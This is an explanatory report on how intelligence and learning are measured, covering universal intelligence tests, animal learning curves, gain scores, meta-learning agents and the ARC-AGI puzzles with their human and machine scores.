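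### The algorithmic intelligence quotient

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, avoid calculating Kolmogorov complexity (K) by generating environments from random programs. Each additional bit makes a program half as likely to come up, so short programs appear more often. The agent's average reward over many random programs is its algorithmic intelligence quotient, or AIQ.

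Their reference machine runs BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction for producing random values. Each turn, the program receives the agent's latest actions and outputs first a reward, from −100 to +100, and then an observation. They discard any program that takes more than 1,000 steps in a turn. They run each program twice, the second time with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random has an AIQ of zero.

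Legg and Veness tested several programs that learn from rewards, most of them on 10,000 sampled environments. With 100,000 turns in each environment, the agents ranked in the order the researchers expected. The random agent scored lowest, followed by an agent that ignores its observations and mostly repeats the action with the best average reward, and then by three versions of Q-learning (a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each situation). MC-AIXI, a practical approximation to AIXI, scored highest. But it learned slowly and did not rank first in shorter trials, so the ranking depended on how many turns the agents had.

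Changing the number of symbols or the layout of the outputs did not change the order of the agents. This is some evidence against the worry about reference machines, but Legg and Veness acknowledge that they tried only one basic machine, BF, and variants of it. They suggest that a language built around lists would favour agents that are good with lists, and one built around logical rules would favour agents that are good with logic. The worry about trivial environments also remains. Almost 40% of the random programs had ten symbols or fewer, and the researchers found the very shortest ones uninteresting, though many programs of around 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible to them.

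### The anytime test and its trial on people

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) wanted a test that could be given to a person, an ape, a program or an extraterrestrial, whether slow or fast, dull or brilliant. It also had to be an anytime test, meaning the tester can stop at any moment and still have a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

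To make the test practical, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe set conditions on the environments. An environment must respond at once, distinguish better agents from worse ones, and be balanced, so that an agent's score isn't high or low regardless of what it does. The test adapts the complexity of the environments to the subject. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also give complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter do. The example of the specialist and the generalist shows why this helps. If the three environments counted equally, the generalist would score 0.5 and the specialist 0.33. Equal weights are impossible with infinitely many environments, so the tester has to stop at some level of complexity.

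Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, tried a simplified version, without the adaptive part, on 20 people from a university department and a Q-learning program. The player moved between coloured cells, whose number rose from three in the first exercise to nine in the seventh. Two other characters, Good and Evil, moved in fixed repeating patterns. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited and Evil left negative ones, but the player had to work out which was which. The whole test took 350 moves. People saw neutral symbols on a screen, and the program received the same information as data.

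Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people 0.237, a difference that was not statistically significant. A sample of 20 is too small to rule out a slight difference, but a large human advantage should have been visible. Both did worse in more complex environments, with correlations between complexity and reward of −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning, so the complexity measure captured some of the difficulty.

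Some of the test conditions favoured the program. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had tuned it beforehand by trying 400 combinations of its settings on random environments of different sizes and keeping the best. Good and Evil also never reacted to the player, so there was little opportunity to plan around another agent. Legg and Veness suspect that the random patterns suited algorithms better than people.

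The researchers concluded that the test was not general enough, not that Q-learning is as intelligent as a university lecturer. They also suspected a deeper problem with drawing environments from a universal distribution. A later review, *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013), distinguishes whether a test is universal from whether it measures intelligence. This one may well be universal, since the same task works for people and programs, but it "does not measure intelligence properly".

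That distinction matters to universal psychometrics, the attempt to measure mental abilities in any kind of system, whether animal, human or machine. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) wrote in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* that every test in practical use either lacked a mathematical foundation or could not assess all kinds of subject, and that most had both faults. The 2013 review describes a universal test as one task with many possible interfaces. An ape might choose between real boxes and receive food, while a program receives numbers. The 2011 trial had no animal subjects, and it shows that successfully adapting a task to different subjects does not establish that the task is a good one.

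### Recent uses of the definition

Legg and Hutter's definition remains influential as a theory. *On the universal definition of intelligence* regards it as among the closest to a consensus definition of intelligence for humans and other agents. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it to place human-level AI, superintelligence and AIXI on one continuous scale, so it does not need to set exact thresholds between them. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) treats it as a special case of a broader ability to produce new examples of a concept from given ones. Universal intelligence is the case in which the examples are courses of action and the reward measures how close each comes to the best possible.

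Researchers still disagree about whether a definition of intelligence should take account of resources. The AI researcher Pei Wang includes adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources in his definition, and Chollet measures how much skill a system gains relative to the priors and experience it uses. Legg and Hutter leave out computing power, arguing that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Their measure still gives higher scores for learning quickly from experience, since an agent that learns slowly misses rewards.

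*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) considers the energy a system uses to achieve its performance. To make the calculation possible, it replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each with a score between 0 and 1 and a weight for its difficulty. But somebody has to choose the tasks and the weights, a choice Legg and Hutter had tried to remove.

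## What does getting faster over repeated attempts show?

The universal intelligence measure adds up an agent's rewards, so an agent that already knew what to do can get the same total as one that learned it quickly. To tell them apart, a tester has to watch how performance changes from one attempt to the next. A system may get faster at a problem it repeats or at solving problems it has not seen before.

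### Thorndike's puzzle boxes

In *Animal Intelligence* (1898), the American psychologist Edward Thorndike described timing hungry cats as they escaped from wooden boxes to reach food they could see outside. A cat could open the door by a simple act, such as pulling a loop, pressing a lever or turning a button. Thorndike recorded how long it took, then put the cat back for another trial.

Most cats clawed, bit and squeezed at everything until one of these movements happened to open the door. In one box, they had to pull a wire loop that hung six inches above the floor. A young cat escaped from this box 24 times, averaging 71 seconds over the first five escapes and 7.4 over the last five. Its times did not fall steadily, as the second escape took 30 seconds and the third took 90.

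Thorndike thought the useless movements were dying out and the one followed by food was growing stronger. If the cat had worked out what the loop did, its times should have dropped suddenly and stayed low. In scores of curves, he found no such drop where the act was complicated or ill-defined. Two cats even failed to escape from boxes after escaping several times. He concluded that the gradual curves represented "the wearing smooth of a path in the brain", not reasoning.

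He did not think that a sudden drop in time always proved reasoning. If the act is simple and obvious, one lucky success can be enough for an animal to learn it, and some cats came close to this with the lever. A sudden drop is better evidence of reasoning when the solution has several steps, because an animal is unlikely to perform the whole sequence by accident and then remember it.

A gradual curve is not conclusive either. Escape times also depend on how long a cat takes to get its bearings and how skilfully it hits the loop. A person who understands at once how a yo-yo works will still improve gradually at using it. Some of the boxes also gave the cats little to reason about. In one, the string ran outside, where the cat could not see it. In another, Thorndike opened the way out whenever the cat licked itself, so there was no mechanism to understand. The cats learned this too, and over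 time the lick shrank to a quick turn of the head.

The curves are therefore good evidence that these cats did not reason their way out of these boxes, but much weaker evidence for Thorndike's broader view that cats and dogs cannot reason at all.

Thorndike also noticed that experience with one box affected behaviour in the next. After six or eight boxes, a cat clawed more at loose objects and wasted less time trying to squeeze through gaps. It also paid more attention to what it was doing, which he was willing to call a change in its degree of intelligence. To test this, he compared five experienced cats with three that had known only one box on a lever that their old habits would not help them work. He thought the results showed that experience had some influence, but that he had too few animals to say more.

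### Harlow's learning sets

The psychologist Harry Harlow studied this second kind of improvement in 1949. *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) describes the experiment and the research that followed. Harlow gave rhesus monkeys 344 problems of the same form. In each problem, a monkey saw two objects, one of which covered food, and could move only one on each attempt. The food stayed with the same object for the whole problem, though the objects could swap sides. The next problem used a different pair.

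The monkeys had to guess on the first trial of each problem, so only from the second trial could their choices show learning. In the first eight problems, they chose correctly on the second trial 52% of the time, hardly better than chance. In the last 112 problems, they did so more than 90% of the time.

Harlow used the term "learning set" for this new ability to solve a problem faster after practice on many others of the same kind. The monkeys could not have carried over answers from earlier problems, because a feature that went with food in one problem might not in the next. They had also practised moving objects to get food before the experiment began. They would improve in this way if they learned a simple strategy of choosing the same object again when it had food under it and switching when it did not.

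Whether practice helped animals learn new pairs of objects depended on the kind of practice. Medin cites an experiment in which monkeys had 2,000 trials with only six pairs, then learned new pairs no better than monkeys without that training. Other monkeys practised with just four objects, but these were combined in every possible way, so an object that was right in one problem was often wrong in another. These monkeys did very well on new pairs. Chimpanzees who had practised with a single pair, in which the correct object kept changing, could apply the strategy to new pairs immediately.

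Psychologists disagreed about what the monkeys had learned. Harlow thought they had acquired a general ability to learn problems of this kind, and doubted that they remembered the individual answers. In later experiments, monkeys remembered the answers very well, in one case with 90% accuracy after one to seven months. Medin prefers a simpler explanation, in which a monkey learns to expect a reward from one of the objects and carries this kind of expectation over from problem to problem. He concludes that forming a learning set "need not be considered a complex abstractive process".

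In either case, the ability is narrow. A programmer could write the strategy in two lines, and the program would choose correctly on the second trial of every problem without having learned to learn. The ability also didn't carry over fully to similar problems. Three monkeys that had learned 168 problems with differently coloured objects were back at chance on the second trial when the objects differed in shape, although they then improved faster than they had with colours.

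Learning one problem and learning to solve a whole series may also depend on different abilities. *Performance of infant rhesus monkeys on discrimination learning* (Harlow, Harlow and colleagues, 1960) compared infants aged 60 to 360 days. The ability to learn a first problem stopped improving at about 150 days. But no group formed learning sets as well as adults, and the youngest hardly formed them at all.

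### Three agents

Suppose three agents face ten problems of the same kind and get three attempts at each. The shortest solution to each problem takes 10 moves, so any moves beyond that are wasted.

| Agent | Moves on the first problem | Moves on the tenth problem | Wasted moves over all ten problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 20, 10 | 40, 20, 10 | 400 |
| B | 40, 20, 10 | 10, 10, 10 | 200 |
| C | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10 | 0 |

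The total for B assumes that its waste shrinks by the same amount from each problem to the next.

Agent A improves within each problem, mastering it by the third attempt, but doesn't improve from one problem to the next. Agent B improves both within and across problems, as Harlow's monkeys did. Agent C makes no mistakes, so it never improves.

C may be extremely intelligent and understand each problem at a glance, it may have practised thousands of such problems, or its designer may have built in the solution. All of these would produce the same moves, so no analysis of the curve can distinguish them. A tester who arrived at the tenth problem would also see no difference between B and C. Testers are usually in this position with adults and trained language models, whose earlier learning they did not observe.

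A tester can investigate C by changing the problem so that preparation no longer helps, for example by reversing the controls or replacing the rules. If C then needs 40, 20 and 10 moves on successive attempts, its earlier flat curve probably came from preparation. If it still needs only 10 each time, preparation is less likely to be the explanation, though the tester has to be sure that C was not prepared for the new version too.

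Another way is to include something that nobody could know in advance. In Harlow's problems, even a very intelligent subject would be right only half the time on the first trial, so a higher score means that the subject already had some information about the answers. Medin reports that Harlow and two colleagues once unintentionally gave young monkeys the same 90 problems again after a month. The monkeys did better than chance on the first trial because they remembered the answers, which would be called contamination in a test of language models.

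A player's first run at a game gives the cleanest evidence, because a run by someone who has already finished the game would partly measure memory. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) used first runs to compare people with AI systems on its unfamiliar games, where the score depends on how few actions each needs.

### How to measure learning

Researchers commonly reduce a learning curve to a single number. They use several:

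- The slope is the average change per attempt, or per problem. Within each problem, A's slope is −15 moves per attempt.
- Trials to criterion is the number of attempts needed to reach a fixed standard, such as three correct answers out of four.
- Second-trial success is Harlow's measure, the share of new problems on which the second choice is correct.
- Cumulative regret, which computer scientists often use, is the total amount by which an agent falls short of the best possible performance. In the table, it is the number of wasted moves.

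The choice of measure can determine which agent ranks first. Agent A has the steepest average slope within problems, agent B improves most across problems, and agent C has the least regret. Regret also shares a drawback with universal intelligence, because it combines what an agent knew at the start with what it learned.

C shows the most obvious fault of a slope, the ceiling effect. An agent at or near the best possible score has little or no room to improve, so it can look like a poor learner.

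*Cue duration determines response rate but not rate of acquisition*, a study of learning in mice, points out a less obvious fault in trials to criterion, which is that the measure can differ between animals that learn at the same rate. Suppose two mice learn that a sound signals food. Both start at zero responses, and each session closes half the gap between a mouse's current response and its final level, so they learn at the same rate. But if one mouse's final level is ten responses and the other's is six, perhaps because it is less hungry, the first reaches a criterion of five after one session and the second after three.

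A gain score is the final score minus the initial score, and it is usually less reliable than either. Reliability is the share of the variance in a score that does not come from random error. If the initial and final scores are equally reliable and equally spread out, then

reliability of the gain = (reliability of the scores − their correlation) / (1 − their correlation)

Suppose the initial and final scores correlate at 0.8. If each score has a reliability of 0.94, which is excellent for a mental test, the gain has a reliability of 0.7. If each has a reliability of 0.85, which is respectable, the gain's reliability falls to 0.25, so three quarters of the variance in gain is noise. This happens because subtracting one score from the other removes most of what they have in common but keeps the errors of both.

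Gains also depend on the starting score. Good luck on the first day will make a person appear to improve less, and bad luck will do the opposite. Equal gains may also not represent equal improvement. Going from 90 to 95 words a minute may be a larger or smaller improvement for a typist than going from 40 to 45, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

### Do more intelligent people improve faster?

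If fast learning is a sign of general intelligence, people who do well on intelligence tests should improve faster with practice. Woodrow (1938), in *The Relation Between Abilities and Improvement With Practice*, found little evidence of this. He had 56 people practise seven tasks for 39 days and also take several intelligence tests. The practice tasks included adding long rows of numbers, solving anagrams, crossing out letters according to complicated rules and estimating lengths.

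The average score rose from 47 to 86 for addition and from 34 to 51 for anagrams. But the factor that best represented intelligence was almost unrelated to the gains. Its weight in them was between −0.21 and 0.01 for six of the tasks, and 0.35 for the letter task, the only one Woodrow thought could be significant. There was also no general factor of improvement, so people who improved a lot at one task did not tend to improve a lot at every other task. Woodrow returned to the question in 1946, and psychologists often cite the two papers as evidence that learning and intelligence are only weakly related.

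Woodrow knew how fragile gain scores are. He used long tests and averaged scores over several days, so his initial and final scores were very reliable. He also warned that a better choice of units would probably change his conclusions about gains considerably, and that 56 people were too few for more than a first approximation.

However, the averaging could hide early learning. For most tasks, his "initial" score was the average of the first five days, and people had practised for a few minutes before that. Anyone who learned quickly in the first hour would have a high initial score and improve little afterwards, and so would look more like agent C than agent B.

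Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2009), in *Associative learning predicts intelligence above and beyond working memory and processing speed*, suggest another explanation for the early results: the learning tasks were too easy to involve much intelligence. They gave 169 students aged 16 to 18 two learning tasks. In the easier one, the students learned 30 pairs of words. In the harder one, they again learned 30 answers, but to only ten words, and the right answer to each word depended on which of three keys they pressed. The students studied the material and were tested on it four times.

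Learning ability, estimated from both tasks together, correlated with g at 0.45. It still helped to predict g after the researchers accounted for working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds) and how fast the students handled simple material, so learning was not just a by-product of those abilities.

This result is easier to reconcile with Woodrow's than it appears, because Kaufman and colleagues used the number of words recalled, not the gain from one round to the next. We can also use their figures to calculate how many extra words to expect from a student whose g is one standard deviation above average, a level that about one person in six exceeds.

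| Round | Harder task: average recalled | Harder task: extra words | Easier task: average recalled | Easier task: extra words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 11.9 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 9.3 | 2.2 | 20.5 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 14.6 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 2.7 | 25.8 | 1.7 |

The more intelligent students had nearly all their advantage by the second round. On the harder task, the average student gained more than nine words between the second round and the fourth, while the advantage grew by only about half a word. On the easier task it shrank, probably because the best students were approaching the maximum of 30. A researcher who measured gains from the second round would have agreed with Woodrow that they have very little to do with intelligence.

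The pairings were arbitrary, so nobody could have known them beforehand. Everyone started from zero, so the number of words recalled equalled the gain. A task like this avoids much of the trouble with gain scores because the tester knows the starting level without measuring it.

Other studies link intelligence to learning in beginners. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, a review of research on expertise, describes an experiment in which people with little or no musical experience learned a simple piano piece. General intelligence accounted for about 30% of the variation in how fast they learned (a correlation of about 0.55). *Creativity supports learning through associative thinking* found that fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning, predicted how well people learned new words. Stored knowledge had no significant effect of its own.

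Some of this connection may be built into the intelligence tests. Many reasoning tests reuse a few rules throughout. *The Prediction of Students' Academic Performance With Fluid Intelligence* explains that people can work out a rule in the early questions and use it in later ones, even without being told whether their answers are right. Such a test is partly a short learning test, so we should expect its scores to have some relation to learning.

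The human evidence therefore supports a link between intelligence and how much people learn when they start from scratch, especially on complicated material, but it gives much less support to the idea that a steeper learning curve always indicates a more intelligent person. A correlation of 0.45 leaves about 80% of the variance in g unexplained, so learning speed on a few tasks would be a poor substitute for a broad test.

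### Machines that learn to learn

An AI system can keep what it learns in several places, and an outside observer may see the same improvement in each case:

- Training can change its weights, the internal numbers that determine how it responds. These changes last.
- It can use its context, which is the record of recent observations, actions and results that it has available as it works. The weights stay the same, and the improvement usually disappears when the record does.
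- Its harness can keep notes outside the model and show them to it again later.

Learning to learn by reinforcement combines the first two. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system's weights to make rewarded actions more likely. If researchers train a system with a memory on thousands of related problems, its weights can come to encode a method for learning from what is in the memory. The researchers then freeze the weights and give the system a new problem, so any improvement on that problem must come from the memory.

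In 2016 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a neural network on a version of Harlow's task. After training, with its weights frozen, the network guessed on the first trial of each new problem and was nearly always right from the second trial on. It had improved across problems by slowly changing its weights, and it improved within a problem by using its memory of earlier trials. Its behaviour resembled that of Harlow's monkeys, which shows that an ordinary training procedure can produce a learning set, though not that the monkeys' brains work in the same way.

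In 2023, DeepMind extended the method to a far greater variety of tasks with its Adaptive Agent (AdA). AdA trained in a simulated 3D world, where a program generated the layout, goal and rules of each task. For example, two objects might turn into a third when they touched, and the agent often had to discover such rules for itself. It had several attempts at each task. The world reset after each attempt, but the agent kept its memory.

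The researchers then froze the weights and tested AdA on hand-designed tasks that it had not seen in training. It improved over a handful of attempts, about as quickly as people did on the same tasks. This was impressive at the time because the agent had to discover the hidden rules by experimenting and remembering the results.

However, the comparison with people covers only improvement within a task. AdA had already trained for billions of simulated steps in that world, while the people relied on what they knew from elsewhere. The test tasks were new to AdA, but its developers had prepared it for tasks of that general type by training it in the same world with the same kinds of rules.

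A system can learn during a test by updating its weights as well as by storing notes. Blind Squirrel, which came second in ARC Prize's competition for its preview games, does both. It keeps a map of the screens it has seen and avoids actions that change nothing or lead back to where it started. Whenever its score improves, it also retrains a small network to judge which actions bring it closer to the next level.

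### Sequences of problems for language models

Most benchmarks give a language model each question separately, so it has no chance to learn from earlier ones. *EvaLearn* (2025) gives the model a sequence of problems to test whether experience with the earlier ones helps with the later ones. Its five measures cover how much a model learns and how fast.

*EvaLearn* tested nine leading models. Those that reason at length before answering usually learned more and faster than the others, although the speed of learning varied a lot between kinds of task. Models with higher ordinary benchmark scores had no clear advantage in learning across all the tasks, which is a reason not to treat such scores as a measure of learning. The nine models are at least a year old, so their ranking is weak evidence about current systems.

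Ceiling effects may explain part of this result. A model that solves most problems from the start, like agent C, has little room to improve and may appear to learn less than a weaker model. *EvaLearn* sensibly recommends looking at the amount and speed of learning together, but a tester would also need to compare models that start at about the same level.

Scores can also rise without any learning if the later problems happen to be easier. To rule this out, a tester can put the same problem first in the sequence for one copy of the model and last for another. If the second copy does better on it, something earlier in the sequence must have helped.

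Earlier problems may help the model only by showing it how long an answer should be or how to lay it out. A useful control is a sequence of unrelated problems in the same format. If these help as much as related problems do, the model has got used to the format and has not learned anything about the kind of problem being tested.

Tests that allow repeated attempts at a single problem need a different control. Suppose a question has four possible answers and the tester tells the system when it is wrong. A program that guesses at random, but never repeats a wrong answer, has a 25% chance of finding the right one on the first attempt, 50% within two attempts, 75% within three and 100% within four. This looks like a perfect learning curve, but the program understands nothing about the question. The tester can compare the system with such a program, or check whether the system does better on the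 next question of the same kind, where the random guesser would start again at 25%.

A tester can find out where a gain is stored by removing the possible sources one at a time. If the improvement disappears when the tester clears the context, the model was relying on the record of its recent attempts. If it remains after that but disappears when the tester deletes the notes, the harness was preserving it. If it remains after both steps, it is probably in the weights.

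## What is skill-acquisition efficiency, and how did the first ARC-AGI tests approximate it?

A system with a flat learning curve may be brilliant or may have practised beforehand, so a measure of intelligence has to account for preparation. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) proposed doing this by defining intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much skill a system gains on new tasks relative to the priors and experience it uses. The paper also introduced a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, as a first attempt to test for this efficiency.

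### Two ways to buy skill

Chollet argues that developers can produce skill at a known task without creating any intelligence. One way is to build in knowledge. An engineer can work out how to solve a question from an intelligence test and write the method as a program. The program will answer correctly, but Chollet considers it no more intelligent than a sheet of paper with a proof on it.

The other way is to add data. A program can store a huge table of game situations with a good move for each, then treat any new situation like the most similar one in the table. With enough recorded play, this would work for any video game, though the program would hardly generalise. Chollet sees the same weakness in OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play of the team battle game Dota 2 and beat top players. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its release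 to the public, players below champion level had found reliable ways to beat it.

### The formula

Chollet attributes skill to a program and intelligence to the learner that produces it. During training, the learner responds to situations from a task and gets feedback. It then produces a fixed program, which the tester runs on new situations. For example, the learner might be a method for training neural networks, and the program might be a network trained to play one game.

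The intelligence of a learner is

the average, over all tasks T in the scope, of ω × θ × [the sum, over C, of p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

- The scope is the set of tasks on which we want to judge the learner.
- θ is the skill threshold, the score at which we count a task as solved.
- ω is the value we place on solving the task, which also puts different scoring systems on a common scale.
- C is a curriculum, one possible course of training. The sum covers only the curricula that bring the learner up to the threshold, and p(C) is the probability of each.
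- GD is generalisation difficulty, P is priors and E is experience.

A second version of the formula replaces the threshold with the highest skill the learner can reach.

The last three terms use Kolmogorov complexity, as universal intelligence does, but Chollet writes it as H instead of K. In his notation, H(S | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when it has X to work from. If S is the shortest program that solves the task, L is the learner before training, and F is the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training, then

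GD = H(S | F, L) / H(S)

P = (H(S) − H(S | L)) / H(S)

Generalisation difficulty is thus the share of the solution still missing given both the learner's initial knowledge and the simplest program that fits its training. (Chollet describes it as the share that these two explain, but his formula and the rest of his discussion require the opposite.) Priors are the share of the solution present in the learner at the start. To measure experience, we add up how much the new data at each training step could reduce what the learner is missing, then divide the total by H(S).

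Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". One of the shortest programs that fit both points outputs "true" for anything above zero. The next point, −0.1, is "true", so this program gets it wrong. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future takes more information than fitting the past. The example shows only that the shortest program can fail, since it would have been right if −0.1 had been "false". Still, Chollet's view differs from universal intelligence, which favours agents that expect the simplest explanation to hold.

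### Three learners

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. A fast learner starts with 400 bits of it and absorbs the other 600 from the training data at once. A slow learner starts with the same 400 bits but has to meet much of the information several times, and every repetition it still needs counts as experience, to a total of 1,600 bits. The simplest program that fits the training leaves both of them 300 bits short. The developer of a third learner has built in the entire solution. If θ and ω are both 1 and training always succeeds, the formula gives these results:

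| Learner | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Slow | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Prepared | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The prepared learner scores zero because it had nothing left to work out. Unlimited data would also produce a zero. If the training data covers every situation in the final test, the simplest program that fits that data already solves the task, so generalisation difficulty is zero. A learner that reached the threshold in only half of its possible courses of training would have its score halved.

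The formula counts information but not computing. A program that started with little knowledge, saw a few examples and then tried billions of possible solutions could score very well. Chollet mentions that other versions of the formula might also count computing, time, energy and risk. ARC Prize (2025) went further when it launched the second test, stating that brute-force search would not represent true intelligence and that it would report the cost of every result.

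### Why nobody can calculate it

Skill-acquisition efficiency, like universal intelligence, depends on the length of shortest programs, and no general method exists for finding that length. To measure it, a tester would also have to find the shortest program that solves each task, then work out how much of that program the learner was missing at every step of training. For a commercial language model, the tester would need access to billions of internal numbers that the developer usually keeps secret.

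The length of any program that produces S is an upper limit on H(S), and better compression can lower that limit. Priors and experience are harder to approximate because each is a difference between two such quantities, and upper limits on two quantities don't determine the difference between them. The tester also has to choose the scope, the thresholds and the values, so two testers with unlimited computing power could still rank the same systems differently.

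Chollet accepts that other definitions may be valid, and presents his as a guide for research and test design. ARC-AGI-1 follows his definition but does not calculate any of its terms.

### An ARC task

Each task shows a few pairs of grids, usually two to five. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver then gets a new input and has to produce its output. In this invented task, 0 is an empty cell and the other digits are colours:

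```
              Input      Output

Example 1     0 2 0 0    0 0 0 0
              0 0 0 0    0 2 0 0
              5 5 5 5    5 5 5 5

Example 2     0 0 0 4    0 0 0 0
              0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0
              0 0 0 0    0 0 0 4
              5 5 5 5    5 5 5 5

Test          0 3 0 1    ?
              0 0 0 0
              0 5 0 0
              5 5 5 5
```

In the first example, a coloured square moves down one cell, so the rule might be "move down one". The second example rules this out, because the square moves down two. Two rules still fit. Either each square goes to the row above the bottom one, or it falls until something stops it. The test input separates them, since under the first rule square 3 would land on a cell that is already occupied. If squares fall, 3 comes to rest on the raised 5 and 1 drops to the row above the floor:

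```
0 0 0 0
0 3 0 0
0 5 0 1
5 5 5 5
```

The solver has to choose the size of the output grid and fill in every cell, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. Chollet originally allowed three attempts per test input, and ARC Prize now allows two.

People probably think of falling because they see the digits as solid objects. Chollet wanted the puzzles to rely only on assumptions of this kind, which he took from the theory of Core Knowledge in developmental psychology. The theory lists four groups of priors that people are born with or acquire very early:

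- Objects hold together, continue to exist when hidden, and affect one another by contact.
- Some objects are agents, which pursue goals.
- Small numbers of things can be counted, compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, symmetries, and insides and outsides.

The puzzles therefore contain no words, arrows or pictures of cats. ARC Prize notes that a test in English, for example, would disadvantage people who don't know the language, however well they reason. Chollet admits that psychologists have not settled exactly which priors are innate, and that his puzzles may not capture them correctly.

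### Where the tests fall short of the theory

ARC-AGI-1 and its successor, ARC-AGI-2, count correct answers. Each task comes with a fixed number of examples, so a system that understood the rule from one example gets the same mark as a system that needed all five. Chollet suggested a better format, which neither test adopted, in which the solver keeps asking for new inputs and receiving feedback until it is reliably right, and the score depends on how much feedback it needed.

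The tests don't measure priors either. Chollet assumed that every test-taker would have roughly the Core Knowledge priors, and wrote that systems with more extensive priors should not take such a test. That rule would exclude a language model trained on much of the internet.

The first ARC-AGI tests also do not control what a system practised beforehand. Chollet wanted a game that nobody could practise for, but *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of 400,000 extra puzzles in the ARC style and a program that generates endless versions of the 400 public training puzzles. Competitors used such material heavily. The private puzzles were still new in their details, so solving them required some generalisation, but the scores do not show how much.

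### What people score

In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) gave all 800 public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 to 1,729 people recruited online, with about ten people attempting each puzzle. On the harder half, the evaluation set, people solved an average of 64.2% within three attempts and 60.2% within two. About a quarter of the participants given this set dropped out early, so the researchers estimated that the three-attempt figure was between 56% and 69%. For 98.8% of the puzzles in this set, at least one person found the solution.

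The last figure is much higher because it takes the best result from a group. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of solving each puzzle. If ten people try a puzzle, at least two of them will solve it 99.8% of the time. Even if each person's chance is only 30%, the figure is 85%. A panel can therefore score 100% even if its members' individual results are quite ordinary. A machine's score is more like one person's score than a panel's.

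In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested 407 people in person, paying them for attending and for each correct answer. They kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved, so the claim that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 follows from how they chose the puzzles. Between two and ten people attempted each puzzle. People succeeded in 75% of attempts when results are grouped by task, and in 66% of attempts at individual test inputs. ARC Prize's launch announcement gave 60% as the average. Participants' results had no clear relationship with any self-reported characteristic, such as occupation or experience with programming and mathematics, which supports the claim that the puzzles need little special knowledge.

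The same announcement compared machines, which had two attempts, with a human average of 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1. LeGris and colleagues reported that figure for three attempts, so 60.2% would have been a fairer comparison.

### From program search to reasoning models

The first successful method was brute-force program search. A developer writes a set of simple operations, such as rotating the grid, cropping it or changing a colour. The computer tries chains of these operations until one turns every example input into the correct output, then applies that chain to the test input. This works for short chains, but 100 operations give a million possible chains of three and a trillion of six. The best entry in 2020 solved 20% of the private puzzles. Between them, the entries solved 49%, and nearly all the successful ones used some kind of brute-force search. Almost half of the test could therefore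 be solved by a method that Chollet and colleagues did not regard as intelligent.

Progress then slowed until 2024, when the winning team, the ARChitects, reached 53.5% with test-time training. For each puzzle, their system made variations of the examples, briefly trained a language model on them, and used the adjusted model to predict the output. It ranked answers higher if they stayed the same when the puzzle was altered in ways that should not matter. The model therefore learned during the test, but it had already been trained on many puzzles of the same type. Another team scored 55.5% but kept its method private, so it could not win a prize.

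In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7% on a semi-private set of ARC-AGI puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. It scored 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. Estimates of the cost vary widely. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, cites $6,677 for 400 public puzzles in the low-compute setting, or about $17 each. The ARC-AGI-2 paper later put that setting at $200 a puzzle and the high-compute one at $20,000. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, give $4,500 for o3.

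ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 and left out the puzzles that brute force had solved in 2020. Most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles used one main rule, but the new ones combine several. In one, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes and fit each into its matching hole. Scores collapsed at first, as these selected results show. The systems were not all tested on exactly the same hidden puzzles, so small differences mean little.

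| System | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute-force search, best entry | 2020 | 20% | 1.6% |
| ARChitects | November 2024 | 53.5% | 2.5% |
| o3 preview, cheaper setting | December 2024 | 75.7% | 4% (estimate) |
| o3 as released, medium setting | May 2025 | 53% | 3% |
| NVARC | November 2025 | not given | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | 96% | 84.6% |

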